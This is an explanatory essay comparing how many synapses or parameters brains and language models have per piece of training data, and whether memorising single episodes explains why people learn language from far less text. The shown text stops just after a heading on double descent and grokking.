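# Parameter-to-data ratios in brains and language models, and whether memorisation explains sample inefficiency

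## What does the argument claim?

The parameter-to-data ratio of a learner is the number of its adjustable parts divided by the number of pieces of data it learns from. This ratio is high for a human brain and low for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The argument claims that this difference explains why people need far less text than a language model does before they can hold a conversation. On this view, people learn from little data because their brains have room to memorise single episodes. A language model has to fit an enormous body of text into comparatively few adjustable numbers, so it has to encounter an idea many times to learn it. If this is right, engineers may be able to close the gap in how much text is needed by building larger models, without a new learning method.

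### Parameters, tokens and gradient updates

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are the numbers in those calculations that training can change. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Parameters are usually compared to synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strength can also change. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) describes new knowledge as a set of subtle adjustments to these connections, some brief and others lasting a lifetime.

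A language model reads text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The goal of training is to lower the average loss.

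It does so by gradient updates. For each parameter, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Then it moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

Engineers choose a small learning rate because the slope describes the loss only near the current parameter values, and a long step can damage what the network has already learned. The slope is also an average over a batch of text, which in a large training run can hold a million tokens or more. A sentence of twenty tokens is a tiny part of such a batch, although a surprising sentence contributes more to the average than a predictable one. So a single exposure to a fact (one occasion on which the learner meets it) usually moves the parameters only slightly towards storing it.

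Pretraining is the long first stage of this process. The network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them using a vast store of general text. In-context learning happens afterwards and changes no parameters. The user puts new information into the prompt, the text that the model is working on, and this information affects the model's later predictions. The online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after one pass through the documentation. This learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

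### Three meanings of sample efficiency

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh defines sample efficiency by how much data a learner needs in a field before it can work there fluently and competently. The definition does not specify what counts as competent or what the learner knew at the start.

Comparisons between people and language models can give opposite results depending on the task. The independent writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do. People are more sample-efficient when the task is to talk sensibly, reason or do a job.

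The starting point matters just as much, and people often treat three different questions as one. The first is how a newborn compares with a network of random parameters when both learn from scratch. The gap in data here is enormous. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. Evolution has shaped the brain, however, so it is disputed whether a newborn really starts from scratch.

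A separate question is how much data an already educated learner needs to acquire one more skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but brings about sixteen years of seeing and moving to the first lesson, so the fair comparison is with a network that has already learned a great deal. Dwarkesh thinks that models still do badly in this comparison. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Some training methods also have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

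The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar point in reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He wrote that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author partly agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a probability of about 60% that a much larger version of an existing system could match human drivers after about two years of varied real driving. Even this optimistic guess involves far more driving than the 30 hours in Byrnes's example.

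Models look best when they learn within a prompt. Gwern lists in-context learning, and an experiment on learning to translate an unknown language from a grammar book, among the narrow comparisons in which neural networks seem about as good as people at learning from small data. The same model can therefore learn very poorly from scratch but quickly in context, so calling it "sample-inefficient" means little unless the starting point is given.

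### Hinton's two remarks

The comparison of synapses with seconds is older than GPT-3. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found the modern study of neural networks, answered questions on Reddit in November 2014 (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014). According to a later copy of his answers (Hinton, *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, 2016), he said "we have a lot more parameters than data" because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a human life lasts about 10⁹ seconds.

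Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning, which is learning from raw experience without a teacher's labels. He did not go on to discuss remembering episodes. He reasoned that only perception can supply something like 10⁵ "dimensions of constraint" every second. At that rate, a life of 10⁹ seconds supplies 10¹⁴ constraints, which is as many as there are synapses. On Hinton's figures, then, parameters outnumber data only if a whole second of experience counts as one piece of data.

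Hinton also thought that the brain needs strong regularisation to keep it from overfitting, which means learning the accidents of its training examples and so doing worse on new ones. The noisy firing of neurons might provide this regularisation, an idea that helped to motivate dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training. Hinton offered the same theory in an interview in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, but warned that nobody really knows why neurons fire in spikes. In the argument about memorisation, the high ratio of parameters to data lets people learn so fast, whereas Hinton saw it as a difficulty that the brain had to overcome.

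In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, Hinton said that GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than the brain. He said that neural networks cope surprisingly well with many parameters and little data, "but people are even better." He expected progress to require both a massive increase in scale and "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

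Hinton's second remark, made in 2023 after OpenAI had released GPT-4, seems to point the other way. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*, reports his reasoning that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hinton suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he described this as a better way of getting knowledge into the connections.

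Hinton's 2023 comparison is about knowledge per connection, whereas sample efficiency is about knowledge per piece of data. A system can store a great deal in each parameter and still need a huge amount of data to learn it. According to RNZ (2024), Hinton later said that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person because it had thousands of times more experience. If the extra experience explains the extra knowledge, the 2023 comparison gives little reason to believe in a better algorithm. Hinton's separate point about speed, which Hamilton also reports, concerns learning after training. He said that a system like GPT-4 can then pick up new things quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new experimental result faster than a school student would.

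### The argument in five steps

The memorisation argument combines the first of Hinton's remarks with a theory of why the ratio matters. Its usual example is GPT-3.

1. A person has more synapses than timesteps of experience: about 100 trillion synapses against roughly 2 billion seconds. GPT-3 has fewer parameters than tokens: 175 billion against a dataset of about 500 billion.
2. A learner with many parameters per piece of data is prone to overfit, and in particular to memorise single data points. This is why people have episodic memory, the memory of particular events.
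3. A person can therefore learn from one example, by storing it and retrieving it later when it becomes relevant.
4. GPT-3 may lack the room to store its training data so clearly. It has to see something often enough for gradient updates to embed the general concept in its compressed summary of the text.
5. So it is uncertain whether models are inefficient because of their algorithms or because they are too small. Greater efficiency may simply emerge as they grow.

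The argument concludes only that size might be the whole explanation, because the first four steps do not establish that it is. Each step could still be false, and different evidence bears on each.

Step 1 treats a synapse as one parameter and a second of experience as one token. It would fail if a second of experience carried as much usable information as many thousands of tokens, or if only a small share of synapses stored anything learned. The brain's ratio could also be higher than Step 1 estimates, since Gwern mentions that many people read results in neuroscience as implying that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. The choice of GPT-3 matters less, because newer models are much larger but also train on far more text.

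Step 2 infers that a learner with the capacity to memorise its data will tend to do so. But a network with room for every training example might still learn a general rule. The step would be weakened if networks with far more parameters than data generalised well and retained few particulars, or if models with a low ratio could recite long passages of their training text. Gwern proposes something close to the opposite of step 2, in which the brain combines a huge surplus of parameters with very large learning steps, and so finds general solutions while failing to memorise much data. Gwern rates this proposal "unlikely", so it hardly refutes step 2, but it does show that a high ratio alone does not determine whether a learner will memorise.

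Step 3 claims that people learn from one example by storing it. The obvious test is whether people who have lost the ability to form episodic memories can still learn quickly. It would also count against step 3 if the single example contributed very little to what is learned. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the case of a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal. The child already divides the world into objects and agents, so the new word fits into an existing category. Most of the learning happened in the years before. Retrieval also depends on earlier learning, because a stored episode is useful only to someone who can tell which later situations resemble it.

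Step 4 implies that after one gradient update on a new fact, a model should not be able to both state that fact and use it. Researchers can test this directly, and a model that could do both would refute the step as it stands. If the model could only repeat the sentence, the result would be harder to interpret, because step 4 concerns general concepts and a model can store a sentence without learning one. In-context learning is not a counterexample, since it leaves the parameters unchanged, but it does narrow the complaint. Models can already learn from one example while it stays in the prompt, but they may lack a way to retain what they learned once it is gone.

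Steps 3 and 4 also compare learners at different stages. The person in step 3 has had years of education and meets one new thing, while the model in step 4 is in the middle of pretraining. A fair comparison would give a single new fact to an adult and to a model that has finished pretraining, and count how many exposures each needs to learn it.

Engineers can raise the parameter-to-data ratio by adding parameters or by removing data. Nobody expects a model to know more after training on less data, so the conclusion, step 5, must mean that a larger model would get more out of the same data. The direct test would be to train a network of about 100 trillion parameters on roughly what one child sees and hears. The largest model that *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses has a rumoured 10 trillion, so for now the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from scaling laws,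 which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of data. Dwarkesh uses one to argue that size alone cannot close the sample efficiency gap.

Step 5 would also be much less appealing if a different algorithm of the same size learned far more from the same data. Besides size and algorithm, the psychologist Frank (2023) discusses two other possible explanations, the knowledge or constraints that infants are born with and the richness of what children see, hear and touch. Byrnes grants that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together" as a story, but he rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If he is right, a brain-sized language model would still learn very differently from a brain.

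## How many parameters per piece of data do brains and models have?

By the figures in step 1, a person has tens of thousands of synapses per second of life, while GPT-3 has less than one parameter per token. But nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, and the choice of units is open to dispute. Part of the difference between people and models is large enough to remain despite both doubts, but another part disappears when the unit changes.

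### Synapses

The usual figure of 100 trillion synapses is based on thin evidence. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* collects textbook values for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, ranging from 60 trillion to 240 trillion. Multiplying the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, by an average of 7,000 synapses each gives a middle value of 140 trillion.

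AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated the whole brain's total from the neocortex. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. This gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

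AI Impacts suspects that another figure in circulation, 700 trillion synapses, is a mistake. It seems to come from multiplying the brain's 100 billion neurons by an average of 7,000 synapses each, but most neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses.

The number of synapses also changes with age. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that a three-year-old has about 1,000 trillion synapses and an adult has 100 to 500 trillion. If that is right, young children have more synapses than adults despite having heard far fewer words. But the estimate comes from an encyclopedia's summary of a medical article, so it is weak evidence.

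A round figure of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) is therefore on the low side for a whole adult brain, which makes it a cautious choice for testing a claim that people have many parameters.

### Words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report on a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. They estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. The estimate includes speech the child overhears, and the amount adults say directly to children can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

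In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) generously estimates that people encounter a million words a month, or about 200 million by age 20. Someone who has read two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years might reach 400 million. Children who grow up with little speech around them may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20. Frank points out that these children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so even the low figure seems to be enough for flexible reasoning.

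Dwarkesh gets 200 million tokens by assuming 2,000 words in every waking hour. That figure is a count of words, and 200 million words would be about 270 million tokens. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Parameters and training tokens

The 500 billion tokens in step 1 are the whole corpus that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, but OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion tokens drawn from it. GPT-3 therefore had about 0.58 parameters for each token it was trained on, and 0.35 for each token in the corpus.

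Later developers chose a much lower ratio. With a fixed amount of computation, they can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and the compute-optimal choice is whichever gives the lowest loss. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small Greek and English models, cites the usual rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.05 parameters per token. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so by this rule it was much too big for its data.

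DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to be the newest large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for which both the parameter count and the amount of training data are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and the final version in August, according to SemiAnalysis. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek, which trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Its ratio is again 0.05 parameters per token.

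Even newer models are about the same size. The French model Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), and the Chinese model LongCat-2.5 has 1.6 trillion (Techkoll, 2026, *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip*). No count of training tokens seems to be public for either.

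All parameter counts for the leading closed models are outside estimates. Dwarkesh assumes about 5 trillion. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* reproduces a press report that GPT-4 "is said to" run on eight models of 220 billion parameters each, which would total about 1.8 trillion. A closed model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (within Dwarkesh's range), would again have 0.05 parameters per token.

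### The ratios side by side

To compare language with vision, we have to measure both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) repeats an estimate from early work on information theory that written English carries only about 1 bit per character. The figure is low because a reader can usually guess the next letter. A token is about four characters long, so it carries about 4 bits, and a five-character word carries about 5.

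| Learner | Data counted | Synapses or parameters | Amount of data | Ratio per second, word or token | Ratio per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Seconds in 70 years | 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁹ seconds | 45,000 | – |
| Person | Words heard by adulthood | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ words | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Person | All senses to adulthood, in tokens (Dwarkesh's estimate) | 10¹⁴ | about 10¹¹ tokens | 1,000 | – |
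| Person | Output of the retinas to age 12 | 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | – | 0.04 |
| Person | Information used in behaviour, to age 12 | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ bits | – | 50,000 |
| GPT-3 | Training text | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ tokens | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Compute-optimal model | Training text | 1 | 20 tokens | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all parameters | Training text | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 0.05 | 0.013 |
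| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, parameters active on one token | Training text | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| Leading closed model (outside estimates) | Training text | 5 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ tokens | 0.05 | 0.013 |

The memorisation argument is based on the top line. Seventy years contain about 2.2 billion seconds, including sleep, and 10¹⁴ divided by that is about 45,000. Hinton's rounder figure of a billion seconds for a lifetime would give 100,000.

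This number can't be meaningfully compared with a model's parameters per token, but GPT-3's training data can also be measured in seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 54 billion seconds, or 1,700 years without a break, to read 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 therefore has about three parameters per second of human reading time. The gap between 45,000 and 3 is still very large, although the first figure covers a whole life and the second covers only reading.

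The second line compares a person and GPT-3 on language data alone. A person has about 500,000 synapses for each word heard, or about 375,000 per token, while GPT-3 has 0.58 parameters per token. The comparison is nearly the same in bits, with a person having about 100,000 synapses per bit of language and GPT-3 having 0.15 parameters per bit.

If everything that leaves the eyes counts as data, as in the retinal line, a twelve-year-old has only about 0.04 synapses per bit. That is lower than GPT-3's ratio and about three times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so the ranges for brains and models overlap. By this count, people don't have more parameters than data. Whether this count is reasonable depends on where the retinal figure comes from.

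### How much does a child see?

The best-known estimate is that of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who then worked at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, argued that a child has far more data than a language model. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes (80 bits) per second, and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years:

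2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 58 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun compared this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these numbers, a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as the model was trained on.

The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second for each optic nerve fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured the rate in guinea pigs in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They showed films of natural scenes to a retina while recording from its ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds and was repeated 60 to 100 times. Any variation in a cell's firing between showings of the same film is noise, so subtracting it from the total variation leaves the information about the film. Average rates for the different cell types were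 between 6 and 13 bits per second, far below LeCun's 80.

Koch and colleagues estimated that the roughly 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's eye together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many, so it would send about 10 million bits per second, the figure Live Science reported. This assumes that human cells send information at the same rate as a guinea pig's and that each cell's signal is independent. Neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so the true total is probably lower.

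*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses this measurement to correct LeCun. It counts 10 million bits per second for one eye and adds only 20% for the other, because both eyes see largely the same scene. Over the 200 million waking seconds to age 12, this comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, the number in the table.

The essay also updates the model's training data to 40 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per token, roughly what a computer needs to store one, the child has seen about 4 times as much data as the model was trained on. At 4 bits per token, the child has seen about 15 times as much. The 4-bit comparison is fairer because the retinal figure already excludes much of what is predictable in each cell's firing, and the text figure should also exclude what is predictable.

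LeCun (2025) later made a similar correction. His slides use a rate of 1 byte per second for each fibre, close to what Koch and colleagues measured, and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each. These figures give totals of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. LeCun still concluded that the child has seen more, but the child's advantage had shrunk from fiftyfold to about 20%, which is much smaller than the error in either total.

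The corrected figure still leaves out images. Byrnes objects that many leading models also train on images, so a comparison that counts what a child sees should count them too. Including them would increase the model's bits of data and lower its parameter-to-data ratio further.

Dwarkesh instead counts sensory input in tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, but he doesn't show how he reached this figure. A total of 100 billion would mean a little under 300 tokens per waking second and about 1,000 synapses per token. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the same input, divided into tokens as an image model would divide it, plausibly matches or exceeds a leading model's entire training text. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. An image has no natural number of tokens, since engineers choose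 how finely to divide it.

### Most of the stream is repetition

Koch and colleagues measured how well a cell's firing tracks what is in front of the eye, which is different from how much a person learns from it. A child who sees the same kitchen every morning for years may learn nothing new about it, even if the signal tracks it perfectly.

The brain also discards most of the visual signal at an early stage. *The restless brain* estimates that about 10¹⁰ bits per second arrive at the retina, 10⁶ leave it and 10⁴ reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Its figure for the signal leaving the retina is about a tenth of the one based on Koch and colleagues, while Zheng and Meister put the upper limit of the optic nerve at 10⁸ bits per second. Across these estimates, a twelve-year-old would have between 0.005 and 0.5 synapses per bit leaving one eye, a range that includes the parameter-to-data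 ratios of both GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The overlap disappears when the data is counted deeper in the visual system. In a podcast interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun described his 10¹⁵ bytes as information that had reached the child's visual cortex. If only 10⁴ bits per second get there, the total by age 12 is about 2 × 10¹² bits, and the child has about 50 synapses per bit.

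The most extreme estimate comes from behaviour. Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist copies two five-character words a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards studied it for 12.74 seconds. A pack can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so the record holder took in about 18 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a child would have used about 2 × 10⁹ bits by age 12, with 50,000 synapses for each bit.

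So the same child has 0.04 synapses per bit if we count bits at the optic nerve, 50 at the entrance to the visual cortex and 50,000 in behaviour.

The last number is appealing because it seems to count only what matters. One objection is that it leaves out whatever the eyes teach the brain without the person noticing, which might be a great deal. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Natural scenes contain edges at every angle across 180 degrees, while these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Their visual cortex partly rewired to match. But even a kitten that had learned the new range perfectly would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister think the other general statistics of natural scenes, such as the usual mix of colours, also come to a few bits each.

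This reply is weaker than it looks, because a lesson that is short to state can still take a lot of data to learn. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Stating this to the nearest percentage point takes about 7 bits, but discovering it takes around two thousand tosses. A child might likewise need years of repetitive visual experience to learn regularities that would fit on a page. The reply also covers only general statistics, such as those of angles and colours. People also learn thousands of faces, places and objects by looking, and these take more than a few bits to describe.

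Text is repetitive too. The figure of 4 bits per token excludes what a reader could guess from the preceding text, but many web pages repeat facts found on thousands of others. Counting only new information would shrink both a model's data and a child's, and nobody knows which would shrink more.

### Blind and deafblind people

Dwarkesh and Byrnes both argue that people born blind do not learn much more slowly than sighted people, which they would if visual data explained why people learn so quickly. Blind and deafblind people lack some abilities that depend directly on the missing sense, but according to both writers they are otherwise as intelligent as anyone else. Dwarkesh concludes that sensory data is not really what makes people smart, and Byrnes thinks this counts against explaining human intelligence by an abundance of sensory data.

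Neither cites a study. The general claim about blind people is hard to doubt, because many of them do demanding intellectual work. The claim about deafblind people needs more care, because someone who lost sight and hearing after infancy had already received visual and auditory data. Byrnes describes only the blindness as congenital.

The strength of the argument depends on how much data blindness removes. Byrnes thinks, from memory, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a blind child gets less than a hundredth of the data a sighted child gets, and has at least 4 synapses per bit by age 12 instead of 0.04. Normal intelligence on so little data would be strong evidence that most visual data is dispensable. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* instead estimates that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position together roughly double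 the visual total. A blind child would then lose only about half of the data, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence.

Blind people might also learn the same things through touch, since a child can learn by handling objects, as well as by looking at them, that they are solid, persist and fall when dropped. This would explain why a blind child's understanding of the world is not impoverished, but it would also support the redundancy objection, because sight would then mostly repeat what touch could have taught. Either way, the 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits are far more than a child needs in order to think.

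Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. This example is less convincing because a sign language is a complete language, and a deaf child in a signing family can follow conversations all day. Frank's children who take in only 30 million words by age 20 are a better example of how little language a person can manage with.

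### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

All of the human ratios treat a synapse as one parameter. LeCun makes the same assumption in an interview reproduced by Language Log, where he says the largest language models are about the size of a cat's brain, which he estimates has 1.6 trillion synapses (about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has 1.6 trillion parameters, but this match is weak evidence about either the model or the cat's brain.

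One way to test whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter is to compare how finely each can be adjusted. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper limit of about 5 bits for the strength of a synapse, or about 32 distinguishable levels. Engineers commonly use 16 bits for a parameter during training, but a finished model often works with fewer. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters use only 4 bits each, according to the technical notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The number of bits per synapse and per parameter therefore differs by a factor of about three at most.

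A synapse may also do more than a parameter. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, while the branches of a real neuron can combine signals before they reach the cell body. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a finding by Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. This is one reason to think 10¹⁴ synapses are equivalent to many more than 10¹⁴ parameters.

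The essay's caution about this comparison is justified. Beniaguev and colleagues didn't test how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one, and that number might also be large. Most of the detail in a real neuron may also do nothing useful, just as an accurate physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters even though a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

Other evidence suggests that a synapse is worth much less. OpenAI's Whisper, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, transcribes English speech nearly as well as people do. The auditory cortex takes up perhaps 7% of the human cortex, so it has about 7 trillion of the cortex's 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 4,500 for each of Whisper's parameters. This ratio undervalues synapses because people use their hearing for much more than transcription, but it is hard to dismiss altogether.

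Brains may have more parameters per piece of data partly because they need many copies of the same circuit. Many image-recognition networks use one set of parameters to detect edges everywhere in the picture. The brain can't share a synapse between two places, so the visual cortex needs a separate edge detector for each part of the visual field. Counting every copy therefore exaggerates how many separate things a brain can learn.

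#### Language regions

Dividing all of the brain's synapses by the number of words heard also seems unfair, because much of the brain handles vision, hearing and movement. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions long associated with speech, cover about 3 of the roughly 50 areas on the standard map of the cortex. If they contain 6% of the brain's synapses, a person has 6 trillion for language, or about 30,000 per word heard.

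This correction almost certainly goes too far. Knowing what "zebra" means involves knowing what a zebra looks like, and that knowledge lies mostly outside the two areas, whereas a language model has to store all its information about zebras in the parameters being counted.

#### Sparse models

Many recent models have two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. A dense network like GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating function sends each token to a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one that is always on, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token.

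The ratio depends heavily on whether we count stored or active parameters. *Does the Mixer Matter?* includes small mixture-of-experts models trained on about 25 tokens per active parameter, close to the compute-optimal rule, but only 4 to 7 tokens per stored parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 0.05 stored parameters per training token, but only 0.0015 active parameters per token.

The number of stored parameters is the right count for judging whether a learner has room to memorise, because an expert that is idle on one token still holds what it learned from others. Each expert also learns from only a small part of the data. If the gating function spreads tokens evenly, each of the 384 experts processes about 1 token in 64, or around 500 billion of the 32 trillion.

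Brain activity is also sparse. Zheng and Meister note that a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times per second, so most synapses are idle at any moment. Counting only a model's active parameters but every synapse in a person would be inconsistent.

A model's total parameter count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of parameters. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 69 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, in which 31.4 billion parameters form a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. A given token uses only a few entries in the table. Almost half of the model's parameters are therefore more like a phrase book than like the connections in a neural network.

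### Which ratios survive a change of unit?

For language, people have far more parameters per token than models do, even if every doubtful choice goes against the brain. Those choices are the lowest textbook count of 60 trillion synapses, with only 6% of them used for language, a keen reader's 400 million words, and 5 bits per synapse compared with 16 per parameter. They give a person the equivalent of about 2,000 parameters per token of language, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

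The exchange rate from Whisper is the most serious challenge to the claim that people have more parameters per token than language models. Applied to the whole brain, it gives a person about 80 parameters' worth of synapses per token, still more than a hundred times GPT-3's ratio. The person's ratio drops to about 1.5 if we also make several unfavourable assumptions, counting only the language regions and using the lowest synapse count and the keen reader's word count. That is close to GPT-3's ratio, but still about thirty times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

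On the main estimates, a person has about 7.5 million times as many synapses per token of language as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has parameters per token. However, the brain is only about 60 times as large as the model. The remaining factor of about 120,000 comes from the person having heard much less language. That people can learn from so much less is what the argument is meant to explain, so only the factor of 60 is a separate fact about brains that could help to explain it. With GPT-3 the split is more even, since the brain is about 570 times as large and the person hears about 1,100 times less language.

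The comparison by sensory data fails because the result depends on which data are counted. The brain's ratio of parameters to data is within the range of the models' ratios if we count raw retinal output, but far above it if we count only the information that people act on. The evidence from blind people is a reason to distrust the raw count, but it doesn't show which other count to use.

If people learn by storing episodes, they have to store sights and sounds as well as words. At 5 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold at most about a fifth of the data the eyes send to the brain by age 12, even if they held nothing else, though they may have room for every conversation a person has had. If people do remember single events because they have parameters to spare, the brain must first compress each event heavily.

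## Does having more parameters than data lead to memorising episodes?

Step 2 of the memorisation argument assumes that a learner with spare parameters will use them to store its examples individually. Artificial networks can do this, but many also learn the general rule, and in some experiments they learn it before they have stored the examples. The evidence from people doesn't fit the assumption well either. They can recognise thousands of pictures after seeing each one once, but the total amount of memory researchers have measured would fill only a tiny part of their synapses' apparent storage capacity.

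### A small example of overfitting

Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with an instrument that reads alternately half a unit too high and half a unit too low. The measurements are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope, and the best-fitting line here is y = x + 0.1. It misses every point slightly, but at x = 6 it predicts 6.1, close to the true value of 6.

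A curve with five parameters, built from powers of x up to x⁴, passes through all five points exactly and predicts 21.5 at x = 6. The curve bends to fit the instrument's errors, and the bends grow quickly outside the measured range. This is the classic case of overfitting, and it makes step 2 look obvious.

Adding still more parameters does not necessarily make a model's predictions worse. Suppose we add five narrow spikes to a straight line, one at each measured position, each changing the prediction only there. This model has seven parameters for five points, so it is overparameterised, and infinitely many settings fit the data exactly. One of them sets the line to zero everywhere and uses each spike to store the measurement at its position. This setting memorises the measurements without learning any pattern in them, so it predicts 0 at x = 6.

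The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters (about 2.2, compared with 59 for the flat line) has the line y = 0.96x + 0.18, and its spikes hold only the leftover errors. It predicts 5.94 at x = 6. This model stores every measurement, including the instrument's errors, and has still learned the rule.

Once a learner has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, what it learns depends on which of the many exact fits training finds, rather than on the parameter count. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, favours fits with small parameters, as in the example.

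### Double descent and grokking

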